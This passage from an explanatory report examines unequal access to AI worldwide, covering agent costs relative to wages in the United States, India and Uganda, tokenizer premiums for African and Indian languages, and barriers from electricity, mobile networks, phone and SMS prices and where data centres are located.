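- $0.60 for output (15,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000)
- $0.08 for an hour of running time

The total is $1.08. This job is small by the standards of current agents. AISI allowed up to 10 million tokens in its software tests.

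A job of that size would be extremely expensive if the agent paid full price each time it reread its own history. Developers therefore store text that the model has already processed and charge much less for rereading it. For Fable 5.2, rereading costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8, and storing new text costs about $10 per million. In a job of 10 million tokens, the agent might reread 9.5 million for $1.90, store 400,000 new ones for $4.00 and write 100,000 for $4.00, for a total of $9.90. If none of the text were stored, the same job would cost about $83.

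Dividing GNI per capita by 2,000 working hours a year gives a rough measure of average hourly pay. This is about $40 in the United States, $1.25 in India and $0.50 in Uganda. Actual wages differ, but the ratios between countries are a reasonable guide.

| Job | Cost | United States | India | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short session with Fable 5.2 | $1.08 | 2 minutes | 52 minutes | 2.2 hours |
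| Long job with Fable 5.2 | $9.90 | 15 minutes | 7.9 hours | 20 hours |
| Long job with GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 | 17 seconds | 9 minutes | 23 minutes |

With Fable, the long job costs about what an average American earns during a coffee break and what an average Ugandan earns in half a week. People working in a language that needs more tokens than English would pay more. If the agent fails and the user has to run the job again, the cost doubles.

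The gap is much smaller when Ugandans use a cheaper model. Luna costs a Ugandan 23 minutes of pay, while Fable costs an American 15 minutes. How well Luna substitutes for Fable depends on the job. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that mid-priced models offer 90% of the capability of the flagships at a sixth of the cost.

On harder work, models with similar test scores can differ greatly in usefulness. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.7% and Fable 5.2 scores 74.2%, according to Anthropic. Opus therefore reaches 91% of Fable's score at half the price per token. But on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many real freelance projects a model completes to a professional standard, Opus completes 21.3% and Fable 41.3%. A freelancer who chooses the cheaper model could therefore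 get about half as much finished work, even though someone asking questions would lose little.

### Will cheaper tokens close the gap?

Tom Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that falling prices alone will not close a growing divide in access to "intelligence itself". Wheeler formerly chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator. The term "token divide" recalls the "digital divide" between people with and without the internet.

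Simple arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose an average American and an average Ugandan each spend 1% of their income on output from Fable 5.2. The American's $803 buys about 20 million tokens a year, and the Ugandan's $10 buys 250,000. If the price halves, they get 40 million and 500,000. Both are better off, but the American still gets 80 times as many tokens.

How much that matters depends on what people use the tokens for. A student who wants to understand fractions needs a certain number of good explanations, and she isn't harmed if a student elsewhere can afford more. For uses like this, cheaper tokens could solve most of the problem, especially since the first tokens spent on a task usually help more than later ones.

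When competitors or opponents use AI, it matters how much of it the other side has. An essay in Tech Policy Press describes a hypothetical taqueria owner in Texas, Maria, who has a free chatbot that cuts her off, while her landlord's lawyer, her insurer and her largest competitor all use AI against her interests. Cheaper tokens would help her opponents as well as her. The same reasoning applies to a software firm in Lagos that competes with one in San Francisco. Jasani estimates that serious work with coding agents costs $4,000 per developer a month, about 25 months of average income in Nigeria. He doesn't show how he reached the figure, though it lies between Uber's cap and what Ramp's heaviest spenders pay.

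One reply to Wheeler is that an agent's price should be compared with the cost of the work it replaces. If the long job above would take a person eight hours, an American on average pay would earn about $320 for it. The agent's $9.90 is 3% of that, so an employer would save money even if the agent failed several times before it succeeded.

The saving shrinks as wages fall. In India, eight hours of work at average pay cost about $10, almost exactly the same as the agent. In Uganda they cost $4, so the agent costs two and a half times as much. An employer there would save money by using the agent only for work that normally requires someone who earns more than about $1.24 an hour, or roughly $2,500 a year. Many programmers and other professionals in poor countries probably earn more than that, so agents could still be worth buying for skilled work. For ordinary clerical work, hiring a person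 would often be cheaper, unless a model like Luna could do the job.

Agents can cost more than staff in rich countries too. Fortune reports that Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia executive, said computing costs his team far more than its employees do. But his team does deep learning research, which needs enormous amounts of computing even without agents, so its budget is weak evidence of what an ordinary office would spend.

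Comparing the agent's price with a wage also assumes that the employer could hire someone. A firm in Kampala that needs a specialist in tax law or chip design may find none at any local wage. Without the agent, it would have to pay a foreign consultant in dollars. By comparison, $9.90 is cheap, if the firm has the money and a card to pay with.

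## Why does the same request cost more in some languages?

A tokenizer is the fixed component of a model that cuts text into tokens. Nearly all tokenizers use more tokens for other languages than for English, so customers who pay by the token pay more for the same request in those languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) found that OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-5 uses 1.57 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, and almost 14 times as many for Santali, a language of eastern India with its own script.

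### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

A tokenizer can use only the pieces on a fixed list, its vocabulary. The list for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 has about 200,000 entries, according to *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026). Most developers build the list by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a large collection of training text.

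Suppose the training text contains "the" 100 times, "then" 40 times, "this" 30 times and "maji", the Swahili word for water, 5 times. The vocabulary starts with the individual letters and has room for three more entries.

1. The most common pair is "t" and "h", which occurs 170 times, so "th" becomes an entry.
2. The most common pair is now "th" and "e", which occurs 140 times, so "the" becomes an entry.
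3. Next comes "the" and "n", with 40 occurrences, so "then" becomes an entry and the list is full.

"Then" is now a single token, while "maji" still takes four, although both words have four letters. The method joined the English pairs first and ran out of room in the vocabulary before it could join the letters of "maji". The same thing happens in real vocabularies. Silfverström notes that "meeting" is one token for GPT-6.1, while its Swedish translation, "mötet", is two.

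Some scripts are at a further disadvantage because many tokenizers build tokens from bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of from letters. An English letter takes one byte, but a letter in the Ethiopic script, which Amharic uses, takes three. If the tokenizer has not learned to join a script's bytes, each letter can become two or three tokens.

Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, so users cannot add their own language's words to it afterwards.

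### Fertility and the token premium

Researchers use two measures:

Fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

Token premium = tokens for a text in one language ÷ tokens for the same text in English

At the same price per token, a text with a premium of 2 costs twice as much as its English version.

To compare languages, researchers need parallel texts, which are translations of the same content. If they compared English recipes with Amharic court rulings, any difference could come from the subject instead of the language. Many studies use FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 sentences that professionals translated into some 200 languages.

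Even with parallel texts, fertility can mislead, because words in some languages carry more meaning than words in others. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) mentions an Eastern Canadian Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". If a tokenizer cut that word into 12 tokens, its fertility would be 12, ten times the English figure of about 1.2. But the six-word English sentence would take about seven tokens, so the premium would be only about 1.7.

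The two measures are related as follows:

Token premium = ratio of fertilities × ratio of word counts

In Arimbur and colleagues' data, posts in Hinglish (Hindi in Latin letters, often mixed with English) needed 1.18 times as many tokens per word as their English translations on GPT-5's tokenizer. The posts also had 8% more words, so they needed 1.28 times as many tokens in total.

### African languages

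*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026), the most detailed study of tokenization in African languages, covers 20 languages and 11 tokenizers in its main run. The 19 languages included in the FLORES benchmark all needed more tokens per word than English on every tokenizer. Somide measured the other language, Nigerian Pidgin, on news articles.

GPT-5's tokenizer used 1.88 times as many tokens per word for the median language as for English. The ratio was lowest for Hausa, at 1.35. It was 7.4 for Amharic and 8.92 for N'Ko, which people in West Africa write in a script of the same name.

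Somide calls these figures premiums, but they are ratios of fertility (tokens per word), so they equal the token premium only if both versions of a text have the same number of words. They probably understate the cost of languages that use more words than English and overstate it for languages that pack a lot into each word, such as Zulu and Amharic. Somide acknowledges that counting words is a problem for such languages. The broad pattern does not depend on counting words, since the Ethiopic and N'Ko scripts also come out worst when Somide counts characters or bytes per token.

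GPT-5 costs $10 per million output tokens, so a 1,000-token reply in English costs 1 cent. At 1.22 tokens per word, that reply has about 820 words. An Amharic reply with the same number of words would take about 7,360 tokens and cost 7.4 cents. If the Amharic reply needed a fifth fewer words, it would take about 5,900 tokens and cost 5.9 cents.

The longer reply would also take longer to arrive, because the model generates one token at a time. Somide calculated that 100 words of Amharic would take 7.4 times as long to generate as 100 words of English at the same speed per token, but did not time any replies.

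Languages that need more tokens per word also fill up the context window faster. The context window is the most text a model can handle at once, including the conversation so far. By Somide's figures, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English, 57,000 of Yoruba, 14,000 of Amharic or 12,000 of N'Ko. A farming service that gives the model weather forecasts and crop data with each question would have to leave out much more in Amharic than in English.

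For a business, the extra tokens can add up to a large bill. Somide imagines a customer service assistant that handles a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words in and 1,000 words out. It would cost about $183,000 (250 million naira) a year in English, $339,000 (460 million naira) in Yoruba and $1.35 million in Amharic. These bills assume an input price of $2.50 per million tokens. At the $1.25 that Arimbur and colleagues list for GPT-5, they would all be 10% smaller.

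By Somide's figures, the fall of the naira also raised the naira price of a token by 51% between January 2024 and June 2026. With Yoruba's ratio of 1.85 and an unchanged dollar price, a Yoruba service in June 2026 would cost about 2.8 times as many naira as an English one did in January 2024.

### Indian languages and other audits

Arimbur and colleagues counted total tokens, so their figures are true premiums. Across 25 combinations of language and script from India, the median premium on GPT-5's tokenizer was 1.82. Most of the widely spoken languages, including Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, had premiums between 1.5 and 2. Punjabi's was 2.62 and Odia's was 5.01.

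They also estimated the monthly bill for a support chatbot that handles 100,000 chats. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that uses the same tokenizer as GPT-5, the bill would be 56,640 rupees (about $600) in English, 89,145 in Hindi and 283,601 in Odia. The choice of model can matter more than the language. With the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the Odia chatbot would cost about 47,300 rupees, less than the English one with GPT-4o.

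Technical text tends to have a lower premium because it contains a lot of English. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) tested translations of 120 programming explanations that left error names and code in English, as teachers often do. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, the Bengali translations had a premium of 1.56, which rose to 1.79 among those written mostly in Bengali script.

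Languages written in the Latin alphabet can still have high premiums. Yoruba's premium of 2.37 was the highest of the five languages Roy and colleagues tested. They suggest that the tokenizer handles Yoruba's tone marks and the dots under its letters poorly. The Yoruba figure is less certain than Bengali's because no Yoruba speaker had fully checked the machine-translated text. Mizo, an Indian language in Latin script, had a premium of about 1.8 to 2.1 on every tokenizer in Arimbur and colleagues' study.

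News reports of a September study by the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR) give a much larger figure, saying that token use can differ between languages by up to 17 times. CLEAR, whose launch LILT's *Introducing CLEAR* (2026) announced in February, works to improve AI for underrepresented languages. IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), which relays an article in Rest of World, says the figure compares the languages that need the most and the fewest tokens, out of 200, in one of the models. If any language needs fewer tokens than English, the largest premium over English is therefore below 17 times. Among the 20 most common languages on the internet, the one that needed the most tokens used 1.5 to 5 times as many as the one that needed the fewest.

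CLEAR found that a language's script matters as well as its number of speakers. Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, does fairly well because it uses Latin letters and resembles Italian and other languages common in the training text.

In an IT之家 article, Pratyush Choudhury, co-founder of the Indian investment fund Activate AI, says a good tutor has to remember a student's earlier mistakes and the explanations she has already had. If those records fill the context window sooner in her language, the teaching gets worse, even if she pays nothing per token.

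### How much have newer tokenizers helped?

The first large studies of the problem appeared in 2023. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, by Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, found that GPT-4's tokenizer needed about 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English and 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, by Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, examined how such differences affected the fairness of API prices.

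Tokenizers have since become more efficient for most languages, and much more efficient for some. The table compares GPT-4's tokenizer with GPT-5's, using token premiums from Arimbur and colleagues for the Indian languages and fertility ratios from Somide for the African ones.

| Language | Measure | GPT-4's tokenizer | GPT-5's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Token premium | 4.78 | 1.57 |
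| Malayalam | Token premium | 8.94 | 1.95 |
| Odia | Token premium | 12.48 | 5.01 |
| Santali | Token premium | 12.76 | 13.72 |
| Swahili | Fertility ratio | 2.02 | 1.54 |
| Yoruba | Fertility ratio | 2.55 | 1.85 |
| Amharic | Fertility ratio | 9.68 | 7.36 |
| N'Ko | Fertility ratio | 8.82 | 8.92 |

Malayalam's premium fell by more than three-quarters, while those for Santali and N'Ko did not fall at all. These changes also make some widely repeated figures out of date. *Building Safer AI for All Languages*, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), warns that AI can be up to five times as expensive in other languages as in English. The premium for Nepali, one of the languages it discusses, fell from 4.77 on GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.62 on GPT-5's.

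Other developers' tokenizers encode Amharic more efficiently. Its fertility ratio is 3.05 with Meta's Llama 4 tokenizer and 2.47 with Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer. For Llama 4, Meta enlarged the vocabulary from Llama 3.1's 128,000 entries to about 200,000 and trained on ten times as much multilingual text. Between the two versions, the average ratio for Amharic and Tigrinya, which both use Ethiopic script, fell from 9.26 to 3.24.

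A larger vocabulary helps a language only if it includes that language's script. Gemma 4 has 262,000 entries but still needs 8.73 times as many tokens per word for N'Ko as for English. Qwen 3, from Alibaba, has only 152,000 entries but a lower ratio of 5.96. No tokenizer is best for every language. GPT-5's does better than Gemma 4's for Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu.

Anthropic and Google do not publish the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini, so Somide and Arimbur and colleagues left these models out of their main comparisons. Silfverström got around this by sending 3,000 sentences to twelve of the newest models, from nine developers, and counting the tokens each one billed. Swedish cost between 32% and 68% more than English, and Finnish up to twice as much. People in some of the world's richest countries therefore pay a premium too, but it is small compared with the premium for Odia.

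### Would equal training data remove the premium?

A shortage of text collected by developers doesn't fully explain why some languages cost more. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages, using the same amount of text for each language. The number of tokens needed for the same content still varied widely.

The researchers then tested whether token counts differed because the training text resembled the test sentences less in some languages than in others. Retraining tokenizers for seven of the worst-affected languages on translations of the same content changed the counts by only about 1%. Giving every language a larger vocabulary lowered the counts but did not significantly narrow the differences between languages.

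Two other changes helped much more: giving each language a vocabulary of the size it needed, and letting tokens run across the spaces between words. Tokenizers normally stop at a space, so in a language with many short words, they cannot combine those words into longer pieces.

Some differences remained even then, partly because scripts take different numbers of bytes. Giving the model raw bytes instead of using a vocabulary would not remove them. The same content takes almost four times as many bytes in Shan, a language of Myanmar, as in English.

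Each of these tokenizers served one language, while commercial ones divide a single vocabulary among about a hundred languages or more. A lack of training text probably matters more for commercial tokenizers, as the N'Ko and Ethiopic results suggest. But Arnett and colleagues' results make it unlikely that more text alone would bring every premium down to 1. Developers would also have to divide the vocabulary differently.

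### Are the answers worse too?

People who pay more because of the language they use often also get worse answers. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* argues that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are scarce online, which limits how accurately AI can serve billions of people. UNDP adds that models follow their safety rules less reliably in these languages.

The gap varies a great deal between languages. Somide collected GPT-4o's published scores in 15 African languages on three tests: general knowledge, arithmetic and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model averaged 74% in Swahili, 59% in Amharic and 37% in Wolof. In Lingala it scored 33% on the sentence test, about what it would get by guessing among the three options. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better in all these languages.

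The most expensive languages did not get the worst answers. The correlation between accuracy and fertility ratio (tokens per word relative to English) was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. Wolof uses Latin letters and needs only 1.52 times as many tokens per word as English, but the model had probably seen very little of it. Amharic is expensive because of its script, but a fair amount of Amharic text was available for training. Somide concludes that cost and accuracy are separate problems. But with only 15 languages, the data are also compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction (a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.5).

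*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when it tested 10 models on exam questions in 16 African languages. Higher fertility went with lower accuracy in every model and subject. The two studies used different models and tests, which may explain the disagreement. Even if the relationship is real, heavy tokenization may not be what causes the wrong answers, because a language with little text online tends to get both fewer vocabulary entries and less training. *TokLens* (2026), a study of tokenizer quality across languages, also finds that better tokenization goes with better performance, but cautions that differences in training data could account for part of this.

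Lundin and colleagues found that models that reason before they answer did better in all kinds of languages, with smaller gaps in accuracy than earlier models. Reasoning also uses more tokens, though, so users may have to pay for the improvement.

High token counts could also discourage developers from training on a language at all. Twice as many tokens probably cost about twice as much to train on, though *The Token Tax* estimates four times as much. The computation needed to compare every token with every other does grow with the square of a text's length, but developers usually cut training text into stretches of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens fill twice as many stretches.

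### Who pays the premium?

Most chatbot users don't pay by the token. In Addis Ababa, a free plan costs nothing and a subscription costs the same whether the user writes in Amharic or English. The extra cost falls directly on the software developers, businesses, clinics and governments that buy tokens through an API. They may pass it on to users or not offer the service in the more expensive language.

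Free users and subscribers can still lose out because their answers take longer and the model loses access to the start of a conversation sooner. If a provider measures usage limits in tokens or computing power, they also reach those limits after fewer questions.

Many people avoid most of the premium by writing in a European language. French takes only 1.18 times as many tokens per word as English on GPT-5's tokenizer, and Nigerian Pidgin takes 1.03 times. Indians who type Hindi in Latin letters used 60% fewer tokens on GPT-4's tokenizer than they would have in Hindi's own script, but on GPT-5's they use slightly more.

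Writing in English does not help people who do not know it, and they are likely to be poorer and have less schooling than those who do. A service can translate for them so that the main model works in English, as the Kenyan telephone service for farmers does, but each translation takes time and money and can introduce mistakes. Somide recommends translation mainly for languages that no model handles well.

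The premium also applies only to the part of a job that is in the user's language. Suppose a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning in English before it gives the reply from the earlier example. The total is 4,000 tokens for an English reply and about 10,400 for an Amharic one, so the Amharic request costs 2.6 times as much instead of 7.4 times. For a coding agent, which mostly reads and writes code, the difference would be even smaller.

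For most of the languages in these studies, the premium is therefore much smaller than the income gap, but it adds to the effect of that gap. An average Ugandan who spends the same share of income on AI as an average American can buy about one-eightieth as many tokens. If she works in Luganda, which takes 2.07 times as many tokens per word as English on GPT-5's tokenizer, those tokens will cover about half as many words as they would in English.

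## How do electricity, networks and data centres limit access?

Cheaper tokens do not help people without an internet connection. The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, are offline. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries.

The data centres that run AI models are even more unequally spread than internet connections. But people can use a data centre on another continent, while they need electricity, a network and a phone where they live.

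### Electricity

About 655 million people had no electricity in 2024, more than 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank (2026) and four other international agencies. One of the four, the International Energy Agency (IEA), also keeps its own count, which put the number at 720 million in 2025 (Øvrebø, 2026, *Rekordmange fikk strøm i Afrika*). The two counts are separate series, so the difference between them does not show that more people lacked electricity in 2025. The IEA's count fell by 15 million that year, the largest drop since 2020.

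New connections barely keep up with population growth. SEforALL, an international organisation that promotes energy access, calculates in *Universal Electricity Access by 2030* (2026) that 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million. It projects that 644 million people will still lack electricity in 2030. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, the number without electricity rose from 376 million in 2010 to 447 million in 2024, according to the World Bank.

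Øvrebø describes sub-Saharan Africa's progress on electricity access in 2025 as the strongest since the IEA's series began in 2000, with large gains in Kenya, Mozambique, Senegal and Uganda. Some households joined the grid, and others got small solar systems or joined a mini-grid, which serves a single village or district.

A small solar system can power a phone well enough to use a chatbot. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, which a 10-watt panel can supply in about two hours of strong sun. A clinic that wants a computer, a router and a vaccine refrigerator needs much more power. Even a grid connection may not supply that reliably, since power cuts are frequent in many African countries. Many households near a power line also can't afford the connection fee or the wiring.

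### Most people without mobile internet live within reach of a network

About 97% of the world's people live within range of at least a 3G signal, according to the ITU, which leaves roughly 250 million without one. The GSMA (2026), the mobile operators' trade body, counts a far larger group, 3.1 billion people, who live within range of mobile broadband but do not use mobile internet. In Africa, networks cover 92% of the population, but only 28% use mobile internet on their own devices, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026).

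| Group | People | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without electricity | 655 million | 2024 | World Bank |
| Without electricity (IEA's own series) | 720 million | 2025 | Øvrebø |
| Beyond the reach of a 3G network | about 250 million | 2026 | ITU |
| Covered, but not using mobile internet | 3.1 billion | 2025 | GSMA |
| Not using the internet at all | 2 billion | 2026 | ITU |

The groups overlap, so their sizes cannot be added together. The last two rows also use different definitions of an internet user. The GSMA counts only people who go online with their own device, while the ITU counts anyone who uses the internet, for instance on a relative's phone or an office computer. People counted only by the ITU can use a chatbot now and then, but probably not whenever they have a question.

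About 160 million people started using mobile internet in 2025, down from 190 million in 2024. At that rate, the 3.4 billion people who do not use it, whether or not they have coverage, would take 21 years to get online even if the population stopped growing.

5G networks cover 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income countries. This gap matters little for typed questions, which a 3G connection handles easily, but it matters more for video and for sending large files to an AI agent.

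### The price of a phone

A GSMA survey in low- and middle-income countries found that handset prices were the biggest barrier to mobile internet, followed by a lack of digital skills. The median price of a basic phone with internet access was $54 in 2024, according to TelecomLead's *Affordable Smartphones Could Connect 2 bn More People*. That was 15.6% of monthly output per person in those countries. By the end of 2025, an entry-level phone cost the poorest fifth of people there 44% of a month's income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa.

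Phones have since become more expensive, partly because of AI. Data centres use so much memory that they have driven up the price of the memory phones need. According to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint, cited by the GSMA, the price of memory more than doubled over the two quarters to early 2026, then rose another 80–90% in the second quarter of 2026, to more than 3.6 times its level before the two increases.

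If memory made up $8 of the cost of a $54 phone, a 3.6-fold increase in memory prices would add about $21. The phone would then sell for $75 if the maker passed on the full increase. Buyers would hardly notice the same $21 on a $1,000 phone. Higher memory prices therefore affect the cheapest phones most, and forecasters expect the market for phones under $100 to collapse this year.

The GSMA estimates that a $30 smartphone would have been affordable for almost 1.6 billion more people, and a $20 one for about 2.2 billion, but says rising memory costs have made both prices unachievable. It wants chip manufacturers to supply more low-cost parts. Its members would gain customers if phones were cheaper, so it has a reason to emphasize phone prices over what its members charge for data and text messages.

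### The price of data

Mobile data has become affordable in most countries. The ITU puts the median price of a basic mobile data package at 1.2% of GNI per capita, below the 2% affordability threshold. In the least developed countries, which the UN defines by low income and other disadvantages, the median is 6.1%.

The World Bank's figure of more than 15%, quoted earlier, differs so much because it divides the price by what an average person has available to spend, which is less than GNI per capita, and because it covers a different group of countries. Mahler and colleagues add that people in those countries spend about 60% of their budget on food, so a 5-gigabyte package would take nearly half of what is left.

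A small data package is enough for someone who only types questions to a chatbot. A 500-token question and a 500-token answer in English come to about 4,000 characters, or 4 kilobytes. Even if the app sends 20 times as much in the background, a 5-gigabyte package would cover about 60,000 such exchanges. Photographs, voice messages and video use far more data.

### AI by text message

Many people have mobile phones that cannot go online or that they do not pay to connect to the internet. *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI*, a post from the Center for Global Development, an American think tank that studies poverty, estimates that roughly a billion people have 1.7 billion such phones.

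Phones without internet access can still send and receive text messages (SMS). A farmer could text a question to a short number, and the mobile operator would pass it to the company running the service. The company would send the question to an AI model through an API and pay the operator to deliver the answer as another text. The farmer needs no smartphone or mobile data, though she may have to pay for the message she sends.

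Using AI by text message is expensive because the operator charges to deliver the answers. For the median phone without internet, the lowest price the post found was $5.33 per 100 messages, at 2025 exchange rates. That is about $380,000 per gigabyte, compared with $6 for ordinary mobile data. Prices ranged from $0.08 per 100 messages in Ghana to $44.75 in Pakistan. The Ghanaian price came from an operator and the Pakistani one from an international messaging platform, so part of the difference may be the platform's fee.

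The estimate that operators' markups may reach 9,000% comes from comparing prices with termination rates, the fees that operators pay each other to deliver texts between networks. Some governments set these fees to cover costs plus a margin. The public rates that the post found averaged $0.06 per 100 messages. The median price is 89 times as high, a markup of about 8,800%.

This estimate is rough because the median price and the average fee come from different groups of countries. Large customers can also negotiate unpublished discounts, which would make the true markup lower. But the regulated fees already include a margin, so delivering 100 messages may cost operators less than $0.06. The estimate would have to be off by a large factor for the usual price to be close to cost.

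According to the post, text messages would account for 98% of the cost of a short exchange with GPT-5. The newest flagship models cost more per token, but the result is similar. With 400 tokens of input and 40 of output, GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about half a cent and the text message 5.3 cents, or 92% of the total. The text message's share would fall to 54% if the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering.

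Longer answers sent by text message can quickly become unaffordable. A message holds 160 characters, or about 25 English words. A 500-token answer would need 13 messages and cost 69 cents to deliver at the median price, though only about a cent in Ghana. Answers in other scripts, such as those used for Hindi and Amharic, usually need more messages because each one holds only 70 characters.

According to the post, entrepreneurs have shelved services for farmers, pregnant women and small businesses because of these charges. Some operators offer cheap messages to selected charities or sell a chatbot of their own, as Africell does in Angola and Sierra Leone. Customers get the one model the operator has chosen, and a local company with a better service still pays the full price. The post recommends that regulators question the charges instead. Cheaper messages could bring more spam, but regulators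 could require an easy way to unsubscribe and punish companies that abuse the system.

Voice calls suit people who cannot read well, as the Kenyan farming service shows, but they need more computing power and are harder to provide cheaply. In a separate piece, the Center for Global Development proposes a fund that would start with voice services in languages that AI already handles well, while paying to develop the technology for other languages. It points to a partnership in Rwanda between the mobile operator MTN and Viamo, a company that provides information by phone. Text and voice services both use existing networks, so they could reach people years before new data centres could.

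### Where the computing power is

A country's share of the world's computing power depends on whether data centres are counted by location, owner or chip supplier. A data centre in São Paulo may belong to an American company and run on chips that another American company designed. It would count as Brazilian by location but American by owner and chip supplier.

Most published figures are based on where data centres are located. *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, reports that only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI added up the performance of the large AI clusters it knew about.

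| What the source counts | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity of all kinds, by location | United States and China: 86% | Microsoft |
| Data-centre capacity of all kinds, by income group | High-income countries: 77%; middle-income: 23%; low-income: under 0.1% | Mahler and colleagues |
| Computing power for AI, by region | Africa and Latin America together: 3% | Brookings |
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location | United States: about 75%; China: about 15% | Epoch AI |

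The 23% for middle-income countries gives too favourable a picture of most of them because the group includes China. If the 86% figure for the United States and China combined is right, all other countries share 14%, much of it in Europe and Japan. The first two rows are only a rough guide to AI because they cover data centres of all kinds, including those that store photographs or process bank payments.

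Data-centre capacity will probably remain concentrated for some years. According to Brookings, about three-quarters of the 23 gigawatts under construction in September 2025 was in the United States.

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute classified countries by the AI chips that large cloud companies offer for rent there. Countries in the "Compute North" host chips suited to developing advanced models, while those in the "Compute South" host chips more useful for running finished ones. Countries where these companies offer no AI chips form the "Compute Desert". The classification is based on where chips are located, and it leaves out chips that companies or governments keep for themselves.

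Counting by owner would make the world look more unequal, because American companies run many of the data centres in other countries. Counting by chip supplier would make it look even more unequal, because nearly every large AI data centre outside China depends on chips from Nvidia or a few other American designers. A government that builds a data centre therefore gains control over the site and perhaps the machines, but still needs foreign suppliers to replace the machines or add more.

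### Training and inference have different needs

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, working on the same job for weeks or months. The chips exchange results constantly, so developers put them close together, with very fast connections and a reliable supply of power. Small data centres spread across many countries could not easily do the same work.

Inference is much easier to divide than training. Each request is a separate job that any data centre with a copy of the model can handle, and a customer can buy as little as one answer. A country can therefore use frontier models without hosting any of the chips, just as people use websites that run on servers abroad.

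A country can have many AI users without being a large centre of AI computing. Microsoft cites the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Norway and Ireland as proof that countries can lead in adoption without their own frontier models or data centres. Norway and Singapore are reasonable examples, but data centres use 20% of Ireland's electricity, and the Emirates are investing heavily in AI infrastructure. All four are also rich and well connected, so they show only that a wealthy country can lead in adoption without its own frontier models. Kenya or Bangladesh would have to buy computing from abroad with much less money.

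Some poorer countries have cheap electricity, which might help them sell computing power to others. Brookings suggests that Brazil, which gets 88% of its electricity from renewable sources, could become a centre for green AI. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in computing power among 85 countries. In the model, several developing countries could produce it cheaply, but few became competitive exporters.

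Production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries because most of the cost is chips and other hardware, whose prices are much the same everywhere. For example, if electricity made up 10% of the total cost, a country that paid half the usual price for it would reduce its total cost by only 5%.

Higher interest rates can easily cancel such a saving. Suppose a company borrows $100 million for chips and repays it over five years. At 5% interest, it pays $23.1 million a year. At 15%, which is not unusual in poorer countries, it pays $29.8 million, or 29% more. If chips made up 70% of its costs, the total would rise by 20%, as much as the largest cost difference in Lokshin's model. Buyers also want to know that their data are safe, that the rules will not change suddenly and that the power will stay on. Lokshin concludes that a lack of trust in institutions holds these countries back more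 than electricity prices do.

### What would a local data centre add?

Shorter delays are a weak reason to build a local data centre, because the network causes little of the wait for a chatbot's answer. The benefit is larger for telephone services like the Kenyan one, which passes each question through several models in turn. If five steps each used a different overseas server and the network added 200 milliseconds to each, the caller would wait an extra second.

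Data laws give countries a better reason to run AI models locally. A government may require medical or tax records to stay in the country, and a hospital can then use AI on them only if the model runs there. But an American company that operates a data centre abroad may still have to obey American court orders to hand over records. A hospital could avoid that by running an open-weight model on locally owned machines. Such a service might need a few dozen chips, far fewer than a national AI centre.

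Brookings also complains that poorer countries produce large amounts of data, but companies process that data and profit from it elsewhere. A local data centre would keep some construction work, jobs and tax revenue in the country. But if a foreign company owns both the data centre and the model, most of the profit will still go abroad.

Local chips also offer some protection if a foreign company or government cuts off access. A country with its own machines and a downloaded open-weight model could keep hospitals and ministries running, though without the strongest closed models. Its chips would eventually wear out, but if the cutoff also stopped deliveries of new ones, the country would still have several years to find another supplier.

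Rationing is a more immediate worry. When computing power is scarce, providers can raise prices or cut allowances, as OpenAI did in October with its $200 plan. Customers in poor countries will often be the first to drop out. Domestic chips would give a government some computing power that it could not lose to richer customers. But a long-term contract for chips abroad might do the same at a lower cost, if the seller honours it in a shortage.

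University researchers who want to train small models or adapt an existing one to a local language need direct use of chips, often for a few weeks at a time. A chatbot subscription does not provide this. Students also learn how to run AI systems by doing it. Small, shared facilities can provide much of the computing that both groups need.

### What would it cost?

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the IEA expects more than 3% by 2030, as Lokshin notes. Their effect on a small power system can be much greater. Low-income countries have only 33.6 watts of renewable generating capacity per person, according to the World Bank. At that level, a 100-megawatt data centre would use the full output of the renewable plants for about 3 million people, and wind and solar plants rarely run at full output.

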